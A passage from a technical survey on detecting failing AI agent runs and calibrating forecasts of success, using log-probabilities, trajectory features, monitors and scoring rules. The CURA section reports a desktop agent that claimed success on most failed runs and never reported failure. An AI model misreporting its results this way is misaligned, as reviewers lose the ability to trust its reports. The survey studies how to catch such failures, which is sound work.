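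They propose a total to which each step contributes

$$\begin{cases} -I(o_t;\,o_0 \mid \text{history}) & \text{if the action gathers information and is well grounded,}\\[2pt] U(a_t)+U(o_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here *U* is the uncertainty of an action or observation, $o_0$ is the customer's first message, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much the new observation reveals about that message. In the example, the agent's question would no longer raise the total, and the customer's answer would lower it. The proposal has no experimental results. It would require a way to classify every action, perhaps a second language model, and an estimate of mutual information, which is notoriously hard to obtain. Both would take extra computation.

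Some errors also come from outside the agent. If the store's database is out of date or the customer reads out the wrong order number, a sensible agent will assign high probability to actions based on the false information. The score leaves out observations, so it doesn't reflect the error.

According to *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026), an agent's confidently wrong action can also produce a misleading observation that makes its next step look more certain. In the example, the newer order does contain headphones, so returning them looks routine. This might explain why uncertainty fell faster in the failed telecom runs, though repeated troubleshooting advice could have had the same effect.

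Mao proposes to carry confidence over from step to step but to reduce it when a tool's result differs from what the agent expected:

$$c_t = \delta\, c_t^{\text{raw}} + (1-\delta)\, c_{t-1}\,\gamma(o_{t-1}).$$

The first term is the confidence computed from the current step's tokens, and δ sets its weight. γ is close to 1 when the last result was as expected and smaller otherwise. Results fall into a few categories, such as success, error or no response. This could catch a failed lookup that the agent ignored, but not the wrong headphones, because the wrong order opens without an error.

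### Predicting failure from what the agent did

A developer can also look for signs of failure in the content of a run instead of its probabilities. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) uses a ready-made text encoder to convert each action and observation into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. It leaves out the agent's reasoning because including it didn't improve predictions in a test with one model.

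A small neural network, Precog-RM, combines these lists into a single point for the whole run. Training moves the points of successful runs at the same task close together and far from those of failed runs. For a new task, the method needs a few runs with known outcomes. It averages the points of the successes and failures separately, then scores each further run by how close its point is to each average.

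They tested it on tau2-bench, BFCL v3 and AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical consultations. Three models produced 50 runs per task, and they counted only tasks that had both successes and failures. The table gives AUROCs for runs of the same task, averaged over the three models, on tasks Precog-RM was not trained on.

| Runs of each outcome with known results | tau2-bench | BFCL v3 | AgentClinic |
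|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.871 | 0.840 | 0.713 |
| 4 | 0.918 | 0.876 | 0.784 |
| 8 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.805 |
| 4, with an untrained network | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

With about 33 graded runs per task, the AUROC reached 0.950 for DeepSeek-V3.2 on tau2-bench. The last row suggests much of the predictive power comes from having graded runs of the same task. Even a network with random weights did well on two of the three benchmarks when it had four runs of each outcome to compare with.

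Gill and colleagues do not compare the method with log-probability, and their figures can't be compared with those of Oh and colleagues, who compared runs across tasks and used no graded runs. The method suits tasks that an agent repeats, such as training problems or a nightly test suite. It can't score a new kind of customer request until someone has graded at least one success and one failure. It also transferred badly to benchmarks it had not trained on, where its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.82 and never higher than the untrained network's.

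Another version of Precog-RM predicts the outcome of unfinished runs, but only once its confidence reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, it stopped 45% of tau2-bench runs early and predicted 84% of those correctly. On BFCL v3, it stopped 37% early and predicted 90% of those correctly. Gill and colleagues also used it to cut runs short during reinforcement learning on the retail tasks. One configuration cut computation by 47.3%, and the trained agent solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after full training and 20.8% before training.

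Some runs can't be reliably predicted before the last step. In AgentClinic, Gill and colleagues had the same model write the final diagnosis ten more times from the same point in each run. For the three main models, 17–34% of runs gave a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses. Even the best possible predictor with access to everything before the diagnosis would have had an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95. For the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, only 3% of runs were mixed and the limit was 0.99.

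Simpler features such as run length can also predict failure, but not equally well in every domain. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 660 runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Failed runs were longer in the airline domain, where length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.740, but slightly shorter in retail, where the AUROC was 0.456. Length would therefore help a summed log-probability predict failure in the airline domain but not in retail. A language model judge did no better, with an AUROC of 0.433 for the probability it gave to its own verdict of failure.

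### Computer-use agents and robots

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, studied a Qwen3.7-plus agent that operates an Ubuntu desktop with mouse and keyboard. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. It claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs and never used its option to report failure. A reviewer therefore can't rely on what the agent reports.

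Kumar and colleagues also found no signal in this agent's token log-probabilities beyond the effect of length, but they don't report an AUROC for it. They had full access to the probabilities only for a second agent, the open UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The best log-probability score for that agent separated false claims of success from true ones with an AUROC of 0.687.

The number of tokens an agent wrote predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.802 for the main agent and 0.818 for UI-TARS. These figures include runs that ended without a claim of success, so they aren't strictly comparable with 0.687. Part of the UI-TARS result is also trivial. 147 of its runs reached the 100-step limit and all but 15 of those failed, so reaching the limit is reason enough to check a run.

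The paper's own monitor combines eight signals, including token count, phrases such as "not working" and unexpected changes on the screen. Its AUROC for the main agent was 0.828, not significantly better than that of token count alone. A related alarm that can go off while the agent is still working detected 42% of failures and gave false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. It caught half of the detected failures at least 31 steps before the end.

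The alarm missed all five failures in the document-editing and media-player tasks. Across all tasks, the failures it missed tended to be quick, with little repetition and a confident claim of success at the end. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about style and would have scored 0.29. With the right content, the same agent scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. The headphones example has the same problem, and there is no obvious reason why log-probability would detect such failures better than the alarm did.

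For robots, the best evidence comes from models that take camera images and an instruction and output movements as tokens. *SAFE* (2025) tested two of them, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, on ten long simulated tasks. It scored each action and used the score most indicative of failure as the score for the whole run. The table gives AUROCs for predicting failure. A trained detector learned from seven of the tasks, so the other three were new to it.

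| Score | OpenVLA, training tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0-FAST, training tasks | π0-FAST, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability of an action's tokens | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Least likely token of an action | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Detector trained on the model's internal features | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

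The mean log-probability was close to chance for both robots, and the least likely token did somewhat better, at least for π0-FAST. Log-probability needs no training, so its results on the two groups of tasks (0.61 and 0.69, for example) differ only because the groups contain different tasks. With ten tasks in all, differences of that size mean little.

Robots may be an especially hard case for log-probability because many slightly different movements are equally good. Measuring disagreement among ten sampled actions partly avoids this problem, since similar movements count as agreement. But generating ten actions took π0-FAST more than twice as long as generating one, which matters when a robot has to react in real time.

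### How many runs a person would have to check

The value of these AUROCs depends on how much checking they save. Suppose a developer wants to catch half of all failures by checking the runs with the worst scores. Assume that the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of *A* then means that the centres of the curves are $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$ standard deviations apart, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To catch half of the failures, the developer sets the threshold at the centre of their curve. If a share *f* of runs fail, the share of runs to check is

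$$\frac{f}{2} + (1-f)\,\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\right).$$

The first term covers the failed runs that are caught, and the second covers the successful runs that are checked along with them. The table gives the number of checks per 1,000 runs.

| AUROC | 2% of runs fail | 10% fail | 50% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random order) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.60 | 363 | 374 | 430 |
| 0.65 | 297 | 314 | 396 |
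| 0.70 | 235 | 256 | 365 |
| 0.80 | 125 | 155 | 308 |
| 0.90 | 44 | 81 | 267 |

At a failure rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.65, a reviewer would check 314 runs to find 50 failures. About 16% of the checked runs would be failures, compared with 10% in a random sample. For GPT-4.1 on telecom, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.624 and nearly half of the runs failed. The score is free, and using it would give a small but real saving, because a reviewer would check about 47 of the 114 runs to catch half of the failures, instead of 57 with random sampling.

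The saving also depends on the failure rate. When half the runs fail, even a perfect score would require 250 checks per 1,000 runs, so no score can save much more than half the work. When failures are rare, a good score saves far more, but a developer needs many more runs to find out whether the score is good.

Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly. For the desktop agent's monitor, with an AUROC of 0.828 and a failure rate of 20%, the formula predicts that checking about 18% of runs would catch 52% of failures. Kumar and colleagues had to reject 20% to catch that many, so the formula's estimate was slightly too low.

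Flagging runs with low log-probability fails more seriously when some failed runs score very high. Suppose 10% of runs fail, and a fifth of the failures are loops or wrong assumptions that score higher than every successful run. If the score ranks the other failures with an AUROC of 0.75, its overall AUROC is 0.60. Catching half of the failures would take about 286 checks per 1,000 runs, fewer than the 374 in the table. But a reviewer who starts with the lowest scores would reach the 20 highest-scoring failures only after checking the other 980 runs. To estimate how many such failures there are, the reviewer has to check some high-scoring runs at random.

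## Turning the score into a probability of success

A rule such as "pay the refund without a signature if the run is at least 95% likely to be right" needs a probability of success, which a run's log-probability does not provide. Run B in the section on length fixed the bug, but its 1,000 tokens had an average log-probability of −0.06, so the probability of its text is e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶.

The agent's probability of success is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that would succeed. An agent that always fixes the bug may do so in very many slightly different ways, each extremely improbable. Exponentiating the mean score gives a more plausible 0.94 for run B, but 0.97 for run C, which got stuck in a loop.

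In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) tested average token probabilities as forecasts of success on tau2-bench. The agent, built on Google's Gemma 4 31B, succeeded in 44.3% of 201 runs, and the forecasts had a calibration error of 0.495.

### Why step confidences cannot simply be multiplied

Another approach is to estimate the probability that each step is right and multiply these estimates. Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, which is correct if errors are independent. With the same probability per step, 98% of runs succeed if the errors always fall in the same runs, but only 60% succeed if no run contains more than one error.

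These figures also assume that every error ruins the run. An agent that opens the wrong file can notice and open the right one, losing only a little time, so the true success rate could be higher than all three figures.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) uses a simple example to show that multiplying perfectly calibrated step confidences can give the wrong probability of success for a run. Two steps both depend on the same toss of a fair coin, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product is 0.25. But if both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds.

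They also derive a limit on the error, assuming that no failed step is ever repaired. Let $p_k$ be the overall success rate of step *k*, and $q_k$ its success rate in runs where every earlier step succeeded. The product of the $q_k$ is exactly the run's success rate *R*. The product of the $p_k$ is off by at most

$$\Big|R-\prod_{k=1}^{T}p_k\Big| \le \sum_{k=2}^{T}|q_k-p_k|.$$

When twenty steps at 0.98 always fail together, $q_k$ is 1 from the second step on. The limit is then 19 × 0.02 = 0.38, and the actual error is 0.31. Each term in the sum equals

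$$|\rho_k|\,\left(\frac{p_k\,(1-p_k)\,(1-R_{k-1})}{R_{k-1}}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step *k* and success at all earlier steps, and $R_{k-1}$ is the probability that all earlier steps succeeded. Since $R_{k-1}$ falls as the run goes on, even a weak correlation matters more in long runs. The limit also becomes useless there. In an example with twenty steps and a 10% chance of failure at each, a correlation of about 0.13 is enough to push it above 1.

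Lin and colleagues could measure this dependence in ALFWorld because the environment includes a planner that computes the remaining steps to the goal. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining plan. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, 62.2% of runs had no errors after 20 steps, whereas multiplying the step success rates gave an estimate of 49.0%. After 50 steps, the figures were 27.4% and 13.9%.

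The assumption that errors are permanent was false. After an agent's first error, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length in about 60% of runs. But only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded, and the figure was 8% for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the error, although difficult games probably also cause both errors and failures.

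Overconfidence at each step can distort the product more than dependence does. If the true success rate per step is 0.90 but the agent reports 0.98, the estimated probability of completing twenty independent steps is 0.67 instead of 0.12. Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of four unrelated questions, which are closer to single answers than to agent runs. Calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 per question to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence changed the product by 0.468, about ten times the effect of dependence.

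Token probabilities are a further step removed, since they don't estimate whether a step is right in the first place.

### Forecasts that go wrong late in a run

A developer can avoid multiplying probabilities by forecasting the outcome of the whole run directly. Lin and colleagues tested such forecasts with four models, using confidence stated in words rather than log-probability. At every step, the agent estimated its probability of eventually succeeding, and the researchers compared each estimate with the run's outcome.

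Two of the models had at most six steps to answer each of the same 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. The other two played ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. In the table, the gap is the average forecast minus the share of runs that succeeded, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Agent and tasks | Calibration error, all steps pooled | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
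|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were more overconfident late in their runs, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 forecasts. Easy tasks finish early, so the runs still going near the step limit are mostly ones that will fail. A forecast that doesn't fall as the steps run out will become overconfident even if it was accurate at the start.

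The pooled error of 0.125 for Qwen2.5-32B largely hides the gaps at late steps, because most of the model's forecasts came from early steps. Lin and colleagues recalibrated all steps together by replacing each stated probability with the success rate observed at similar values in other runs. This made the late gaps harder to see, because it lowered the pooled error to 0.028 but left those gaps almost unchanged.

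They also compared the agents' forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked outcomes slightly better than the baseline for Qwen2.5-32B (an AUROC of 0.591 against 0.562), but the difference could be due to chance. For Gemini, stated confidence was clearly better. On ALFWorld, the baseline ranked outcomes much better than stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama. Part of the baseline's advantage there comes from pooling the steps of short and long runs, as in Hathidara's ALFWorld test.

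Llama's forecasts were worse than chance, as runs with higher confidence tended to fail more often. Recalibration reduced the calibration error to below 0.001, but only by making every forecast nearly the same number, and the AUROC became 0.498, which is about chance.

### A calibrator with 48 features

Zhang and colleagues used token log-probabilities to forecast success. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, summarises each finished run in 48 numbers.

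| Group of features | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Change between steps | 19 | Average rise in confidence from one step to the next; difference between the first and last steps |
| First and last steps | 14 | Average confidence in the last step; how uneven its token confidences are |
| Stability | 10 | Average variation within steps, and how much this differs between steps |
| Length | 5 | Number of steps; average number of tokens per step |

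A logistic model multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_jx_j)}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights and the constant *b* to graded runs. The full version uses all 48 features. The reduced version sets many weights to zero, which left an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, the method was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained on the same kind of data.

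The agents wrote Python code and could search the web. They attempted up to 500 tasks from each of eight benchmarks. Seven of these consist of questions with short answers: SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA (general knowledge), MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Only GAIA, whose 165 tasks can involve websites, documents and several tools, tests agents broadly.

The table compares the method with simpler scores on three of the benchmarks. "Rescaled" means Zhang and colleagues adjusted all confidences with a single fitted number, a technique called temperature scaling, which does not affect how the agent samples.

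| Score | SimpleQA, calibration error | SimpleQA, AUROC | GPQA, calibration error | GPQA, AUROC | HLE, calibration error | HLE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Mean log-probability, last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Mean log-probability, whole run | 0.110 | 0.692 | 0.414 | 0.649 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
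| Whole run, rescaled | 0.077 | 0.691 | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.433 | 0.570 |
| 48 features | 0.075 | 0.727 | 0.124 | 0.704 | 0.072 | 0.617 |
| Reduced features | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

Temperature scaling cut the whole-run score's calibration error on GPQA by two thirds but barely changed its AUROC. It preserves the order of the scores, so it can't improve the ranking. The small changes in AUROC probably arise because different parts of the data got slightly different adjustments.

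The reduced model improved the ranking by 0.06 to 0.09 over the whole-run mean. Its large calibration gain on HLE is less impressive, because a constant forecast would have scored about as well. The error figures imply that the agent succeeded on only about 10% of HLE questions, and always forecasting 10% would give a Brier score of about 0.09, compared with the reduced model's 0.090. Temperature scaling can't lower forecasts that far, because it normally pulls high confidences towards 0.5 but not below it. A logistic model can, because its constant *b* can lower every forecast.

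### Which features mattered and how well they transferred

Zhang and colleagues fitted the reduced model five times on each benchmark. In these 40 fits, the most important feature most often came from the first or last step. The unevenness of token confidences in the last step and the variation in the number of tokens per step each ranked first in five fits, more than any other feature. The last step mattered especially on GPQA, while the model relied on a wider mix of features on SimpleQA.

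Length may matter more than the grouping suggests, because one of the most frequently selected features, "attention entropy", mostly depends on the number of tokens in a step. It is the entropy of the tokens' confidences after each is divided by the step's total, and it doesn't use the model's attention. If half the tokens in a 100-token step have a confidence of 1 and the other half 0.5, the entropy is only 0.06 lower than if all were equal, while doubling the number of tokens raises it by 0.69.

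On 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, the five length features alone had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. The 0.843 is higher than the reduced model's AUROC on any single benchmark, so both figures are probably due partly to the features distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones.

Transfer worked well between similar tasks. A reduced model trained on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.732 on HotpotQA, almost the same as one trained on HotpotQA itself (0.729), and a slightly lower calibration error. On GPQA, however, its AUROC was 0.629, compared with 0.706 for one trained on GPQA.

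A model's ability to rank runs can transfer to a new benchmark even when its calibration does not. A model trained on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE, with AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.644. But its calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the model trained on HLE, presumably because the agent succeeded far more often on MMLU-Pro and the forecasts still reflected that higher success rate.

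Zhang and colleagues trained a general calibrator on the other seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. It had a lower calibration error than a reduced model trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from forecasting 50% for every task. These results are encouraging for ranking new kinds of tasks, but the calibrator's output is not yet a useful probability.

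### Scoring the forecast at every step

Raghu and colleagues argue that none of the usual measures properly tests a forecast that changes during a run. At each step *t*, the agent or a calibrator reports a probability $F_t$ that the run will succeed. The correct value of $F_t$ is the share of runs that would succeed if the same agent continued many times from that point. This share can fall after a mistake and rise again after a recovery.

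A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the right probability, and only that, gives the best expected score. The logarithmic rule, for example, awards $\log F$ after a success and $\log(1-F)$ after a failure. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns −0.61 on average and reporting 0.9 earns −0.76. Raghu and colleagues apply such a rule *S* at every step and add up the results with fixed positive weights:

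$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,S(F_t,Y),$$

where *Y* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 otherwise. The best report at each step is the true probability at that step, so the whole sequence of true probabilities gets the best expected total.

AUROC lacks this property because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, and calibration error lacks it because a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated. Combining a run's forecasts into one number before scoring them can even reward false reports. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 at the first step and then becomes 0.7 or 0.3. The average of the true values is 0.6 or 0.4, but the best final forecast is 0.7 or 0.3. A forecaster scored on the average should therefore report 0.9 or 0.1 at the second step, to bring the average to 0.7 or 0.3. If the score uses the minimum, the forecaster should report 1 at the first step, because a report of 0.5 would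 remain the minimum even if the probability rose to 0.7.

Raghu and colleagues compared forecasts on three benchmarks. They recalibrated each forecast on half of the runs and tested it on the other half. They scored the forecasts with the logarithmic rule, where values closer to zero are better, and gave more weight to early steps.

| Forecast | tau2-bench | HotpotQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
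| Mean token probability of each step | −1.641 | −1.201 | −0.453 |
| The same, recalibrated | −0.687 | −0.673 | −0.433 |
| Action tokens only, recalibrated | −0.685 | −0.676 | −0.436 |
| Stated confidence | −6.351 | −2.642 | −0.569 |
| The same, recalibrated | −0.679 | −0.677 | −0.425 |
| Average success rate for every run | −0.687 | −0.679 | −0.436 |

Recalibrating stated confidence on tau2-bench improved its logarithmic score by 5.67, while its AUROC fell from 0.623 to 0.611. Much of that gain arises because the logarithmic rule very harshly penalizes near-certainty of success when the run fails. Squared error fell from 0.543 to 0.243.

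The comparison with the last row matters more for a developer. Once recalibrated, token probabilities forecast success about as well as giving every run the average success rate. This fits the weak AUROCs that Oh and colleagues measured on tau2-bench. A forecast from the whole run might still do better, since these forecasts used one number per step and ignored the step's position.

A weak score also gives forecasts that are too similar to act on. On tau2-bench, recalibration turned stated confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 into 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. If refunds needed a signature whenever the forecast was below 95%, every refund would need one.

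### Fitting and checking a calibrator

A developer needs graded runs of the same agent on the kind of tasks the calibrator will be used for. Runs that reach the step limit belong in the data. In WebShop, 145 of Raghu and colleagues' 500 runs reached the limit, and another 192 ended because the agent's output was malformed. They exclude the malformed runs and propose counting each run that reached the limit as partly a success and partly a failure, weighted by the chance that the agent would have succeeded with more time. That suits research on what an agent could eventually do. But if the deployed agent has the same limit and the customer gets nothing when it stops, both kinds of run are failures.

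Next, the developer sets some tasks aside for testing. All attempts at one task, and all steps of one run, must go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the calibrator can learn which tasks are hard and appear to predict success on new tasks.

A simple calibrator for finished runs uses the mean score *m* and the number of steps *n*:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bm+c\log n)}}.$$

The developer fits *a*, *b* and *c* to the remaining tasks. Suppose *c* is zero, *a* is 2 and *b* is 20. Run A, which gave up early, then gets a probability of 0.50, run B gets 0.69, and the looping run C gets 0.80. The calibrator can be right on average over many runs and still rank these three wrongly. If *b* is negative, higher scores went with failure in the data. Raghu and colleagues set the weight to zero in that case, so their one-score calibrator gives every run the average success rate.

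Calibration needs fairly few graded runs. In resampling tests on HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues found that fitting on 25 runs improved on the agent's stated probabilities about three quarters of the time, and fitting on 200 almost always did. More runs did not improve the AUROC. A model with 48 features needs more data than one with two.

On the held-out tasks, the developer should compare the full calibrator's Brier or logarithmic score with the scores of two baselines, the average success rate and a calibrator that uses only length. If it doesn't beat both, the log-probabilities add nothing. AUROC is also worth reporting.

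The developer should then divide the test runs into short, medium and long ones and compare the average forecast with the success rate in each group. Forecasts made during a run should be grouped by the number of steps taken so far, because the final length is not yet known and often reveals the outcome. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test, 77.1% of the Qwen runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13.3% of those that reached the limit. The developer should allow for a larger gap between forecast and success rate in small groups, since the success rate of 30 runs has a standard error of about 9 percentage points when half of them succeed.

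A calibrator fitted to single runs is not calibrated for runs picked by their score. The best of eight scores is usually high, partly by luck, so the calibrator will tend to overestimate the selected run's probability of success. A developer who picks runs this way should fit the calibrator to selected runs. Picking the highest-scoring run doesn't require calibration, as Wang and colleagues observed with Soft Self-Consistency.

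A new model needs a new fit, because its token probabilities and success rate will both be different. The same applies to a new prompt, new tools, a different sampling temperature or a different mix of tasks. If the ranking still holds and only the success rate has changed, as seems to have happened between MMLU-Pro and HLE, adjusting the constant *a* may be enough. This takes fewer graded runs than a full refit, but fifty runs can still estimate a success rate near 50% only to within about 14 percentage points.
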